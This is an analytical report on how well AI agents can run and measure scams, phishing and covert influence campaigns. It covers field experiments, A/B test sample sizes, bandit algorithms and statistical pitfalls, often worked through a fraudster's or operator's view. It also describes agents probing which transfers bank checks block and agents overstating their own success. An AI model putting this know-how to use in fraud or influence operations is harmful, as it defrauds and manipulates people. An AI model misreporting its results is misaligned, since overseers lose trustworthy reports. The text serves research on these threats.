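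Most trials of AI-written phishing emails measure nothing beyond whether people click a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared emails personalised by AI with ones from human experts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison during a university's security training. Heiding and Lermen's study of older people counted participants as "compromised" if they clicked a link. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) is even further from measuring payment, because it asked people what they would do with a phishing email rather than observing what they did.

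Three other experiments measured more than clicks. Gressel and colleagues had participants chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave a voice agent control of a web browser and tested it on five scams, with a researcher playing a credulous victim. *I Do Intend to Deliver* counted simulated payments.

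| Study | Participants | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanich and colleagues | Recipients of almost 350 million spam emails | 28 tried to buy | Attempted purchases |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people in four groups | 54% clicked on AI emails, 54% on experts' emails and 12% on control emails | Clicks |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 people at a university | 10.0% clicked on personalised AI emails, 24.2% on emails personalised by people and 3.9% on generic emails | Clicks |
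| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | 11% clicked on at least one AI email | Clicks |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers | 46% installed the AI partner's app and 18% the human partner's | Compliance with a harmless request |
| Fang and colleagues | Researchers acting as victims | 36% of runs succeeded overall, and 20% of bank transfers | Completed actions, including a real transfer |
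| *I Do Intend to Deliver* | Language models acting as buyers | 61% of conversations ended in payment | Simulated payments |

None of these experiments measured how much money an AI agent could take from people who didn't know they were in a study. The voice agent made the only real bank transfer, but its target was a researcher who had already agreed to go along with the scam, so the transfer shows that the agent could operate the bank's website, not that it could persuade anyone. Each scam was tried only five times, so a 20% success rate means one success.

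The voice experiment shows how useful an immediate signal can be. The successful transfer took 26 actions, including one failure to find the recipient, two incorrect entries of the amount and two other mistakes. The website responded to each action, so the agent could see the problem and try again.

The phishing trials gave conflicting results on whether AI can match a skilled person. In the smaller trial, AI emails did as well as experts' emails, but each group had only about 25 people. Czybik and colleagues found that emails personalised by people did more than twice as well, though there were only about 100 of those. They used small models that could run on their own computers, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets, so their result is stronger evidence that personalisation helps than that people will keep outperforming AI. Click rates could be higher elsewhere,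 since the university had warned everyone about the training.

The romance-baiting trial is the closest to a long scam, and it illustrates the credit assignment problem. Ten people installed the app the AI recommended, while four installed the one the human partner recommended. Participants also trusted the AI more, by their own report, and several praised it as a good listener. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so part of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Even in a controlled study with every message on record, the researchers can't fully separate the effects of the conversation, the partner and the request.

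### Will scam agents share what works?

Wesselink and colleagues describe a future in which thousands of agents run romance scams from start to finish. Each agent tries different ways to build trust and obtain money, and the others adopt the most successful tactics. The agents also vary their transfer requests to learn which payments a bank's security system will stop. BCG estimates that automation could cut the cost of running scams by 90% or more and at least double the number that succeed. The article gives no calculation for either figure, and BCG sells advice to the banks it is warning.

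According to the June 2026 article, models couldn't yet do all this, but might be able to run scams lasting days or weeks within one to two years. Some of the necessary abilities already existed. The agent in the romance-baiting trial, built from models released in 2024 and early 2025, kept up a relationship for seven days. The dating-app network that Anthropic exposed had thousands of AI personas talking to real people. Heiding and Lermen also expect attackers to test different emails and models on small groups before using the best ones widely.

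Criminals already share successful methods too, but in the documented cases people do the sharing. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers collected prompts that had worked and gave them to staff. This was still an emerging practice, reported by fewer than 35% of the 34 people they asked about AI. The "Date Bait" network used AI to write its performance reports, but OpenAI does not describe any agent that changed its own tactics in response to payments. Such an agent could still exist without AI companies having seen it.

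An AI agent could most plausibly learn which tactics work where results are quick and have few possible causes. A marketplace scam can end after three turns with one request for money, so an agent could compare many attempts in a day. A bank also accepts or declines a transfer quickly, but its decision shows whether the transfer passed the bank's checks, not why the victim agreed to it. Romance-baiting offers much larger payments but far worse feedback about the conversation, because each payment follows weeks of messages and often a change of staff. An agent that handled the whole relationship would avoid the handover and have complete records, but it would still have only one final result for hundreds of choices.

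## Why is it hard to know whether persuasion or an influence campaign worked?

A romance scammer may wait six weeks for a payment but at least learns which victim paid, while someone who spends that time trying to turn voters against a bus tax may never learn whether any of them changed their minds. The effect is probably small, may fade before the vote and isn't recorded anywhere, and other events are moving opinion at the same time. Political scientists, advertisers and armed forces have all tried to measure effects like this, and they still get only rough answers, usually with far better data than a covert operator could get.

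### Small effects disappear among ordinary variation

A field experiment tests a real campaign on real people, usually by contacting a randomly chosen group and leaving a similar group alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts in US elections, and added nine new ones. In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months before a general election moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The nine new studies, all of doorstep conversations, found an average effect of zero.

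An effect this small is very hard to detect. Suppose a researcher sends leaflets to half of a large group of voters, then compares how the two halves voted. If the electorate is evenly split, she needs about 39,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so a shift of 0.13 points would take about 2.3 million in each half. She needs fewer people if she asks them beforehand how they intend to vote, but then she has to survey them twice.

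Online advertising has the same problem. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, the researchers removed political adverts from the feeds of some of these users, chosen at random. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the study but could not block publication. Facebook users whose feeds were unchanged saw an average of 23 political adverts a week. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised they were, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted.

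The campaigns may still have got good value for money. The best estimate was that $1,000 of Facebook advertising gained 14 net votes, counting a voter who switched sides as two. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a loss of one vote to a gain of 30. An earlier study estimated that television advertising gained about six votes per $1,000. Even with tens of thousands of participants and Facebook's records, the researchers could not tell whether Facebook adverts were useless or five times as effective per dollar as television adverts.

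Other experiments in the same project made bigger changes to what people saw. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that people who lost access to the platforms altogether took less part in politics, mainly online, but that losing Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Another study from the project, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshared posts spread political news without detectably affecting beliefs or opinions.

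Companies that sell ordinary goods also struggle to tell whether their advertising worked, even when they know exactly what each customer buys. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large experiments in which US retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital adverts. Most of the experiments reached millions of people, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A company might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

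Lewis and Rao titled a 2013 draft of their paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. The returns are hard to measure because purchases vary so much. The standard deviation of sales, which measures how far customers differ from the average, was often ten times the average itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that customers spend £10 a month on average, with a standard deviation of £100. An advert costs 10p per person and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, so the advert breaks even if it raises average spending by 20p. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the shop needs about four million people in each group. To tell a campaign that breaks even from one that makes a 10% profit, a difference of 2p in spending, it would need about 390 million in each group, more than the population of the United States.

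The number of people whose responses someone can measure limits how much they can learn about whether a campaign worked. Sending more messages with AI doesn't make purchases or votes less variable.

### Effects can fade before they count

Campaigns that contact voters early often seem to persuade them when researchers survey the voters soon afterwards. The table gives the averages from the earlier studies that Kalla and Broockman pooled.

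| Type of vote | Time of contact | Time of measurement | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Last two months | Around the election | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election | More than two months before | Soon after contact | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election | More than two months before | Later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measure | Any | Any | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

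In one television experiment, an early gain of 5.4 points had vanished by the later measurement. Only two of the pooled studies tracked an early effect over time, so the evidence that effects fade is weaker than the evidence that they are small. Kalla and Broockman did see the same pattern in their own work, however. They suggest that an early message can raise something voters haven't yet considered. By election day, voters have heard the arguments from all sides and most fall back on their party. Ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a law or policy, carry no party label, which may be why contacting voters still works there.

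An agent that surveyed people the day after sending a message could record an effect that had disappeared by the time they voted. Surveying more people would make the next-day estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the effect lasted until the vote.

Measuring too early can also miss an effect. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, distinguishes "acute" effects, which follow a particular event, from "chronic" ones, which build up through repeated targeting and are especially hard to estimate. Someone who reads hostile stories about the courts for five years may come to trust judges less, even if no single story had a measurable effect. But real court cases during those years could also have reduced that trust, which makes it hard to tell how much the stories contributed.

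A campaign that waits for the true outcome has very little to learn from, since a national election may come only once every few years. A campaign with enough money can partly reduce this problem by running experiments earlier. Working America, the canvassing organisation that ran Kalla and Broockman's nine studies, used early field experiments to find groups of voters who responded to its message. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that follow-up studies showed these groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls, experience and intuition. But the method requires canvassers, repeated surveys and people willing to answer them, and it found persuadable groups only in some elections.

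### Nobody can look up a changed mind

Because ballots are secret, a campaign can't check how anyone voted. US states record who voted, so researchers can measure turnout directly, but they have to ask people which candidate they chose. Allcott and colleagues used official records to measure turnout and donations, and survey answers to measure the choice of president. People don't always answer such questions accurately, and some claim to have voted when they haven't.

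Most people who read a political post also give no sign of what they thought of it. Masick, a US military officer who has assessed influence operations, describes this problem in *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments*. One example is a US State Department team that joined online discussions in Arabic to challenge hostile views of America. Its evaluators pointed out in 2011 that the team might have persuaded silent readers, but that there was no way to be sure. They also cited a theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority. A post with 40 angry replies might therefore have persuaded 400 silent readers or none.

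Turnout records allow a more direct test. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recruited about 13,500 people to use a tool that recorded the adverts they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the 2016 US election. The researchers then matched participants to official voting records. Among people who had seen adverts meant to discourage voting, 65.9% voted, compared with 67.8% of similar people who had not. The estimated gap was about 17 percentage points for non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely fought states.

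These figures need caution because people were not randomly assigned to see the adverts. The advertisers may have targeted people who were already unlikely to vote. Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past turnout, and found little sign of this bias when they checked against voting in 2012. But the gap was not statistically significant when they compared the group with people who saw only other political adverts, or with people who saw no political adverts. Some estimates for smaller groups were also imprecise. Even with official voting records, researchers still have to estimate how many people would have voted if they had not seen the adverts.

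### A campaign that follows a trend can't easily measure its own share

Masick gives the example of a health organisation running a handwashing campaign when COVID-19 arrives. People wash their hands much more, but probably not because of the campaign. *The Elephant in the Room* (Buck, 2019) describes a campaign to make people more optimistic about their country's future. If the economy improves during the campaign, surveys will show more optimism whether or not the campaign had any effect.

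Influence operations often make their own effects harder to measure. According to CREST, Russian operators look for divisions and grievances already circulating in a country and amplify them, so opinion might have shifted anyway. Suppose support for the town's water rule falls from 52% to 45% during the mining company's three-month campaign. If support in similar towns fell by six points without a campaign, the company may have caused a fall of only one point. But that estimate has a margin of error of about six points, because it combines four surveys of 1,000 people each, before and after in both places.

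An agent that is good at spotting trends will have even more trouble measuring its own effect. If it always picks subjects that people are already getting angry about, opinion will move in the direction it wants after nearly every campaign, even if its posts persuade nobody. The agent would then seem to be learning to persuade when it was really learning to forecast opinion.

A campaign can seem to have worked when it mostly reached people who already agreed with it. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans before the 2016 election. They repeatedly surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users and collected the posts of every account those users followed. About 15 people, or 1% of the users, accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts. Strong Republicans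 had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. An operator who checked how this audience voted would have found many Trump supporters, but most of them would probably have voted for him anyway.

When Eady and colleagues compared people's views before and after the campaign, they found no meaningful link between exposure to the agency's posts and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting, including decisions to abstain or back a third party. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The researchers couldn't establish which posts people read, and they did not study the agency's work on other platforms or the effects of hacked and leaked material.

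Randomly assigning who sees a campaign would separate its effect from that of a trend, because the trend affects both groups. But the agency had little control over who saw its posts. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users.

Even a clear signal such as a donation can mislead a campaign about its effect. In the 2020 advertising study, 46% of the presidential adverts that Facebook users saw asked for money, but removing political adverts had no detectable effect on how much people gave. Allcott and colleagues suggest that few participants may have donated through adverts, that those who did might otherwise have given another way, or that the effect was too small to detect. A campaign that credited its adverts with every donation made through them could greatly overestimate their effect.

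Buck, who led research at the communications firm M&C Saatchi World Services, argues that it is possible to establish what a campaign caused. He recommends comparing similar people who did and did not see it, while tracking economic, political and other events that could explain a change. This is better than only comparing opinion before and after the campaign. But people matched by age and income may still differ in what they choose to read, and that may be why only some of them saw the campaign.

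### Measuring what was done and what changed

Armed forces distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance records what the operation did, such as how many leaflets it dropped or how many people it reached. A measure of effectiveness records what changed as a result, such as whether those people now trust their local government. Buck complains that people often mistake the first for the second. An AI agent could easily make this mistake, since its logs already contain a complete count of its posts.

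US and NATO doctrine, the official guidance on how their forces operate, requires both kinds of measure. *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations* (Chojnacki and Harrell, 2026) found that this doctrine contains little on how to infer what caused an observed indicator. In an example the paper discusses from US doctrine, a force wants more of a city's residents to take part in civil government, and one indicator of success is fewer anti-government rallies. But rallies may become rarer because people support the government, because the police have made protest dangerous, because the opposition has turned to less visible methods, or because of the season.

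Information operations are hard to assess partly because they don't leave physical evidence. After an air strike, a drone can photograph the damage. A change in morale or trust happens in people's minds and may take months, while commanders have to make decisions much sooner. Chojnacki and Harrell argue that this pressures commanders to judge too early, using proxy metrics. It may also bias planners towards bombs and other weapons with visible results. A general manual probably couldn't solve the problem, because each operation needs its own counterfactual. Masick points out that a chemist can prepare an identical test tube and leave it untreated, but there is no identical copy of an audience.

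Chojnacki and Harrell recommend a method developed for the CIA in which analysts list several explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. This should make analysts less likely to settle on a flattering answer, but it can't help them choose between explanations that predict the same evidence. Chojnacki and Harrell tried the method only on past wars whose outcomes they already knew.

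Masick also admits to acting as both operator and evaluator, and to trying to make operations look successful. An AI agent that runs a campaign and reports on it would have the same two roles, and agents already overstate their success on much simpler tasks.

### Does no detected effect mean no effect?

A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure to the Russian posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each. The study is therefore good evidence against a large shift, but it can't rule out one as big as those margins. The researchers still think the posts are unlikely to have had more than a minor influence, because a small group of people who already leaned towards Trump saw most of them.

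The study's results on opinions leave similar room for doubt. On 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, it ruled out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But it also cites a large field experiment in which adverts about political issues had effects of about 0.01 standard deviations. If the Russian posts had worked as well as those adverts, the study would probably have missed the effect.

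Voters are also unusually hard to persuade in a presidential election, because they already know the candidates and most have chosen a party. The council vote on the water rule is more like a ballot measure, where Kalla and Broockman did find effects. So a campaign that failed to change votes in a presidential election might succeed in a town.

Kim and colleagues argue that averages can also hide strong effects on a targeted group. They studied whether paid adverts affected turnout, while Eady and colleagues studied whether mostly unpaid posts affected opinions and choice of candidate, so they could both be right. But the 2020 advertising study looked for differences between groups and found no significant effect on votes or attitudes among people likely to see many political adverts, and no sign that effects differed for undecided, Black or Hispanic voters. Most of its adverts were ordinary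 campaign material, so it doesn't show whether messages designed to discourage voting work on the people they target.

These field studies all cover campaigns from before the spread of chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues note in their paper on AI swarms that conversations with AI have since changed strongly held beliefs in the laboratory. That is not evidence that a covert campaign can do the same to people going about their lives.

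The operator may also want something other than changed votes. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the Internet Research Agency's aims included spreading uncertainty and distrust. They suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because learning about a manipulation campaign can confuse people as much as the campaign itself. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Arguments about Russian interference led some people to doubt that the election was legitimate, and that doubt may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

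If a campaign's goal is distrust, its operator can immediately count news coverage of it as a success. But coverage shows only that journalists noticed the campaign, not that it reduced anyone's trust, and trust in many institutions was already declining. An operator who counts persuasion, confusion and exposure all as success also risks explaining away every failure, because almost no result would then be a reason to stop. CREST, whose cases include the Social Design Agency's efforts to smear British public figures, thinks Russian operators probably keep investing in their work because they believe it is having an effect.

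## What can A/B testing at scale tell an AI agent?

A campaign that relies on surveys and elections to measure its effect gets a few unclear results a year, but AI agents might get around this by experimenting constantly. In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI swarms may run millions of small A/B tests. They also imagine learning agents that run thousands of experiments an hour and use the responses to infer how people intend to vote. These are projections, and the article doesn't describe a swarm that has done either. Software can easily write and post that many versions, but it is harder to find enough people to see them and to make sure that each version reaches a similar audience.

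### What random assignment does

Suppose the mining company's contractor wants to compare a message about jobs with one about water bills. If he posts the first on Monday morning and the second on Saturday night, different kinds of people may see them. If he instead picks at random which message each reader sees, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and mood, and in traits he didn't measure. Any difference in how they respond then comes from the messages or from luck, and he can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck could produce.

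An A/B test compares the two messages with each other, but not with sending no message. If the jobs message lowers support for the company by one point and the bills message lowers it by three, the test will correctly rank the jobs message higher, and the contractor will then spread a message that hurts his own cause. He would need a third group that saw neither message to find out that both reduce support.

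### How many people a test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people, n, who must see each version:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The variance measures how much individual results vary. For a yes-or-no result that happens at rate p, it is p × (1 − p). The difference is the gap between the two versions that the test should be able to detect. The number 16 comes from the standard choices of a 5% chance that the test reports a difference when the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance, called 80% power, that it finds the gap when the gap is real.

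Suppose 1.0% of readers click one headline and 1.2% click another. The average rate is 1.1%, so the variance is 0.011 × 0.989, or about 0.0109. The difference is 0.002, or 0.000004 when squared. Sixteen times the variance, divided by the squared difference, shows that the test needs about 43,500 readers for each headline. The table applies the same rule to payments and survey answers.

| Result | Rates compared | People needed per version | Expected count for each version |
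|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1.0% and 1.2% | About 43,500 | 435 and 522 clicks |
| Payments | 0.10% and 0.15% | About 80,000 | 80 and 120 payments |
| Stated support | 50.0% and 50.5% | About 160,000 | 80,000 and 80,800 supporters |

The fraudster therefore has to approach 160,000 people to compare two scripts, even though one works 50% better than the other. If it worked only 20% better, like the better headline, he would need about 440,000 people for each script. That is ten times as many as the headline test, because payments in this example are ten times rarer than clicks.

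The scammer wants a payment, which he can observe for free. At 1.5 cents per conversation, the price in the simulated marketplace scam, 160,000 approaches would cost $2,400, and about 200 victims would pay him along the way. A campaigner who wanted 320,000 survey answers at, say, £1 each would spend £320,000 to learn which of two messages was half a point better. She could count clicks much more cheaply, but clicks may not reflect support.

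A million headline tests of this size would need 87 billion views. Even at just a thousand tests an hour, the imagined swarm would need 87 million views every hour. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports that Upworthy, an American website famous for its clickable headlines, ran 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015. Those tests used 538 million views in total, which the swarm would use in about six hours.

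### Can much smaller tests still help?

An operator may need less certainty than the rule provides. A scientist wants to avoid announcing a difference that isn't there, but someone choosing between two headlines has to pick one anyway. In each of the three examples, a test with a tenth of the recommended sample would put the better version ahead about 81% of the time, and one with a hundredth would do so about 61% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The strongest argument for micro-tests is that an agent that made thousands of choices with 61% accuracy would do better than one that guessed, though the gain from each test would be small.

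How small a gap a test needs to detect depends on how much versions usually differ. Upworthy's records are the best public evidence on this. For almost every article, its editors wrote several headlines, showed them to randomly chosen readers and compared the clicks. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that the average version got 3,569 views and 54 clicks, a rate of 1.52%. By the rule above, a test of that size can reliably detect the difference between click rates of about 1.5% and 2.4%, but not a much smaller one.

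One test compared three headlines about fracking near New York, each with about 2,700 views. The one that mentioned Yoko Ono got 34 clicks, and the others got 19 and 15. Two equally good headlines would differ by as much as the top two did about one time in 20. In another test, one headline got 120 clicks and its rival got 41, each from just over 4,000 views, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

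*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) gives the click rates for four more tests. The last column below shows the rule's estimate of how many views per headline it would take to distinguish the best headline from the runner-up.

| Subject of the article | Best headline | Runner-up | Views needed per headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault in the military | 0.92% | 0.21% | About 1,800 |
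| A girl's opinions of cartoon children | 1.10% | 0.85% | About 25,000 |
| Cannabis | 0.94% | 0.79% | About 61,000 |
| Superheroes and immigration | 0.65% | 0.56% | About 119,000 |

Only the first of these four examples would have had a clear winner at Upworthy's average of 3,569 views. Four examples are too few to generalize from, but a larger sample gives a similar result. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, examined 1,695 Upworthy tests in which every headline had at least 3,000 views. One headline clearly beat all its rivals in only 190 of them (11%), after a correction for making several comparisons at once. Many of the other tests may have had a best headline but been too small to identify it.

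An agent can also pool its tests. Robertson and colleagues combined 12,448 Upworthy experiments, with over 205 million views, and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. That would move a typical rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. A single test would need about 2.2 million views per headline to detect an effect that small, so pooling can reveal patterns that no ordinary test could.

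But general patterns help only modestly in choosing between particular headlines. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, used features such as length, pronouns and emotional words to predict which of two headlines did better. Their predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on the results of about 12,000 tests. It picked the winner of a new test 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Stronger models may do better, and a large archive of past tests could at least give an agent a starting point.

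### How a live test can go wrong

Upworthy's editors watched the results as they came in and stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough. Stopping this way makes false winners more common, because an early lead may only be luck. Someone who checks a test ten times at regular intervals, and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, will find a winner between two equally good versions about 19% of the time. An agent that checked every minute would find false winners even more often, unless it used statistical methods that correct for repeated checking.

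Random assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. After publishing the Upworthy archive, its creators found signs that a caching system had served a single version at a time to large numbers of readers. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to treat all tests from a period of more than six months as not randomised. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. Upworthy had its own engineers and controlled its website, whereas a covert operator usually has to work on other people's platforms.

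### What bandit algorithms save

An ordinary A/B test keeps showing the weaker version until the test ends. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) describes how Yahoo used to test headlines on its front page. For the first hour after an article appeared, each headline had an equal chance of being shown. After that, Yahoo showed only the one with the most clicks per view. Up to 24% of all views came in that first hour. With four headlines, three-quarters of those views, or up to about 18% of the total, would go to headlines other than the best.

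A bandit algorithm reduces this waste by changing each version's share of views during the test. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because it works like a gambler finding out which of several machines pays best while still playing them. One common type scores each version by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its click rate so far. It shows the version with the highest score, records the result and recalculates. The bonus shrinks as a version collects more views, so a version that was unlucky at the start keeps a large bonus and gets another chance, while one that has done badly over many views is shown less and less often.

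Ye and colleagues tested a bandit algorithm that starts with a language model's predictions, treating them as if they were data from earlier views. In simulations based on Upworthy's records, it earned 4–9% more clicks than testing first and then committing to the winner, and 2–7% more than a plain bandit. These figures imply that the plain bandit earned only about 2% more clicks than testing first.

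A bandit algorithm shows weaker versions to fewer people during a test, but people's responses vary as much as before, so it can settle on the wrong version when there are few views. It also collects less data on the versions it abandons and so gives a poorer estimate of how much worse they were, though this hardly matters to a fraudster who wants money rather than knowledge.

Delay matters more, because a bandit algorithm can adjust only as fast as results come in. The speed that Schroeder and colleagues describe is therefore realistic mainly for signals that arrive immediately, which for most influence campaigns means engagement.

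### Ordinary posting isn't an A/B test

An influence operation that posts different messages from different accounts isn't running an experiment, because any difference in views could come from the messages or the accounts. In the Russia-linked operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57.

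One tweet got 2,600 times as many views as another, but it came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the other came from an account with 827. Per hundred followers, the tweets got about 25 and 7 views, a less than fourfold difference. Even that difference might come from the time of day, or from one influential person sharing the tweet. Because each text appeared on only one of the accounts, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the account.

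The number of views also overstates the amount of evidence. All 150,000 views were of the same text from the same account, so for comparing texts they amount to one trial. The useful sample size is closer to the number of posts, and views vary enormously from post to post. If posts commonly get seven times as many views as the median post, or a seventh as many, then by the rule above, an agent that randomly assigned two kinds of message to posts would need about 1,900 posts of each kind to detect a 20% difference in views. Gligorić and colleagues cite a Twitter study in which facts about the author and the author's past success accounted for nearly all of a model's ability to predict a tweet's popularity.

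### Advertising systems choose who sees each version

The A/B testing tools on paid advertising platforms such as Facebook may not solve this problem. They randomly assign which advert each user is eligible to see, but the platform's algorithm then shows each advert to the eligible users it predicts are most likely to respond. These may be different kinds of people for each advert, a pattern researchers call divergent delivery.

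In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) report that adverts in the same test reached different mixes of men and women. They helped the City of Detroit test 14 adverts, 12 for city jobs and two for local charities, which reached about 96,000 people over three weeks. Half of those people were women, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw adverts for a domestic violence officer, 47.4% for a patrol officer and 57.0% for a charity advert showing children in a classroom. These gaps are modest, but gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could check, and the algorithm uses far more information about each user than advertisers can see.

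Divergent delivery can make the worse advert appear to win. Suppose a campaign tests two adverts against the bus tax, one about fares and one about traffic. Commuters click on the fares advert 3.0% of the time and the traffic advert 3.5%. For everyone else, the rates are 1.0% and 1.2%, so the traffic advert is better with both groups. But if commuters are 80% of the people who see the fares advert and 20% of those who see the traffic advert, the overall click rates are 2.6% and about 1.7%, and the fares advert appears to win easily. Showing the adverts to more people would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

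Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often the versions in an A/B test reach different kinds of people. Across 181,890 A/B tests, they compared the people who saw each version on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests that compared an advert with no advert, only 0.16% were that large. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them access to data outsiders lack but also an interest in defending its tools.

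They reasonably argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, since an advertiser wants to know how an advert will perform once the algorithm starts choosing its audience. An agent that runs the winning advert on the same platform, to the same target group, can use the result without knowing why the advert won. The agent makes a mistake if it concludes that the wording itself is more persuasive and reuses it in private messages or on another platform.

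Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same settings, such as audience, budget and placement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in the tests that met their strictest conditions, but only three in the sample did, and a search covering two years found just 17 more. Academic researchers have to take similar precautions. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comment sections affect behaviour, needed a special design to keep the platform's choices from distorting its results.

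### People in a network affect one another

An A/B test also assumes that what one person sees doesn't change how anyone else responds. Upworthy ran only one experiment per page to reduce interference between tests, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024). But people on a social network share posts and argue about them, so what one person sees can change how others respond.

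Suppose the mining company's jobs message lowers support for the water rule by four points among the townspeople who see it, and the bills message does nothing. If people who saw the jobs message repeat it to neighbours who saw the bills message, support in the bills group may fall by two points. The test would then show a difference of two points when the true effect is at least four. A test can also overstate the difference. If a ranking algorithm gives more space to whichever post is ahead, the other post gets fewer views, and the gap between them grows for reasons unrelated to how convincing they are.

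Researchers can deal with this by assigning whole towns or communities to a version, so that most conversations are between people who saw the same version. But a test on 40 towns then has an effective sample size closer to 40 than to the towns' total population. The interference also gets worse as a swarm grows. If thousands of accounts are testing different messages on the same voters, each voter sees many of the messages, and every test affects the results of the others.

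### Why the best of many noisy tests is overrated

Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a post and shows each to 1,000 people. If every version has a true click rate of 1%, each should get about ten clicks. By chance, the top version will typically get about 16. The agent would think this version works 60% better than average, but when it posted that version again, the rate would usually fall back to about 1%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It gets worse with more versions and smaller samples, and a strategy of millions of micro-tests involves both.

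Medical trials show the same effect. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 trial results and estimated that a result just large enough to pass the 5% threshold overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Smaller studies exaggerate more. A headline test with a tenth of the recommended sample would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time, and would then overstate it nearly threefold on average. With a hundredth of the sample, the chance of finding a significant difference (the test's power) falls to about 6%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a 2014 simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with that power, in which significant results were nearly ten times too large and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction.

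If every version had the same number of views, the one with the highest click rate is still the best choice, even though its lead is exaggerated. This exaggeration does more damage when an agent compares tests of different sizes. Small tests produce the most extreme results, so an agent that ranks versions by click rate will tend to promote those with the least data. It may also spend heavily on a winner whose true advantage is too small to cover the cost.

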